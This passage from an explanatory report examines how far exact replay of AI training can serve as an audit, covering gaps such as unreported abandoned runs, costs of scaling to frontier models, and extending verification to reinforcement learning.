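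- Filtering by others. Gensyn took its text from four public collections and relied mostly on their filters. An auditor can check that the run used these collections, but can't learn from a replay which pages their makers removed or why.
- The choice of seed. Gensyn used 42, a popular default among programmers, so a search for a favourable seed seems unlikely. But the seed is not the only thing that determines the data order. The order of the files also depends on a hash of each source's name, so renaming a source would reshuffle it.
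- Abandoned runs. Gensyn describes two serious faults in earlier attempts and how it fixed them. It did so voluntarily, and the hashes would be the same if it had tried fifty recipes and mentioned none.
- Reasons. A replay shows that the program skipped ten steps under a rule. It doesn't show whether Gensyn wrote the rule before the run or after seeing a spike, or why it chose a limit of 5.

A developer could narrow some of these gaps by publishing signed hashes of the code, data and plan before training starts, and then taking the random seed from someone else. The dates would show that the skipping rule was set before the run began. Abandoned runs are harder to detect, because a developer can fail to register them. Secure hardware could help if it logged every job on the cluster, but the auditor would need to know that the developer had no other cluster.

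### Carrying the method over to frontier models

The largest developers would have to accept a big slowdown. If exact replay made training 5 to 7 times slower, the $2.75 million estimate for a 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model would rise to roughly $14 million to $19 million, and a run that already takes months would take years on the same hardware. Better software could reduce the slowdown, because Open-1B's cluster used only about 5% of its GPUs' theoretical speed.

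The slowdown was smaller on six machines because Gensyn's machines communicated over a slow network, which held back PyTorch more than it held back software that was already slow. PyTorch would lose less speed on a faster network, so the result doesn't show that the problem disappears at scale. Gensyn's method of adding gradients across machines also scales poorly, because it sends the full gradient in every round of pairing. It took 1.13 times as long as the standard method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six. A power of two would do better, because six machines can't be paired evenly in every round, but 1,024 machines would still need ten rounds.

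Replaying training on one device gets harder as models grow. Open-1B stores each weight in 2 bytes and the optimizer's two running averages for that weight together in 8, so its full state takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. In the same format, the 375-billion-weight K2-Horizon model would take 3.75 terabytes, so an auditor would need many GPUs or would have to move the state in and out of storage during each step. Saving a checkpoint every 100 updates throughout that model's 450,000 pretraining updates would take about 17 petabytes. Developers of very large models also split single layers across GPUs or send tokens to different subnetworks, which adds more sums that they would have to compute in a fixed order.

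An honest developer could also fail the audit if a faulty chip gave one wrong result during training, because the replay would not match the record. The developer would need to detect such errors during the run or explain them afterwards to the auditor's satisfaction.

Frontier developers are also unlikely to publish their data. Choi and colleagues suggest that they could instead publish hashes and let auditors replay chosen segments on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. If the auditor has no suitable hardware, the developer could retrain a chosen stretch on its own machines and save checkpoints much more often. The auditor would then pick one of the shorter stretches between checkpoints, and the two could repeat this until the stretch was short enough for the auditor to replay.

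A developer who can't accept the slowdown could use ordinary software and a carefully measured tolerance, as in the gradient comparison by Su and colleagues in the previous section. This provides less certainty than requiring identical bits, but it may be reasonable for most of the run, with exact replay for short, sensitive stages such as safety fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning

Open-1B covers only pretraining, in which all the data exist before the run begins. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed has the same limit, but they extend it to data that arrive in stages by having the developer derive a new seed from each dataset before training on it. The extension works only if each dataset is so large that the developer can't search for a favourable order, and a batch of a few hundred answers might be too small.

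The developer could store every answer and its reward, and the auditor could replay the updates from them. The replay would show that the updates followed from the stored answers, but not that the model wrote those answers or that the declared grader scored them. A developer could add a human-written answer with a reward of 1, and the replay would still match.

To check the answers, the auditor also has to repeat the sampling. A counter-based generator makes this possible in principle, because the random number for an answer's 500th token depends only on the seed and the token's position. The auditor calculates the model's probabilities at that point and checks that the random number selects the stored token. This can be much faster than generating the answer again, because all the tokens are already known and the computer can process them together. However, the inference engine must give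 the same probabilities whatever else it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab's software did this, but an auditor may also need matching results on different kinds of hardware.

Asynchronous training causes another difficulty, because a single answer may begin with old weights and end with newer ones. The log has to record which version of the weights produced each token, and the developer has to keep every version or be able to recreate it.

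Some graders are easier to check than others. An auditor can rerun a program that compares a mathematical answer with a reference, and can rerun a language model that grades answers if the developer has kept its weights and instructions. The auditor can't reliably repeat a task that involves a live website, because the site may have changed. The developer can store what the site returned, but the auditor must trust that copy unless the site or an independent server signed the response at the time.
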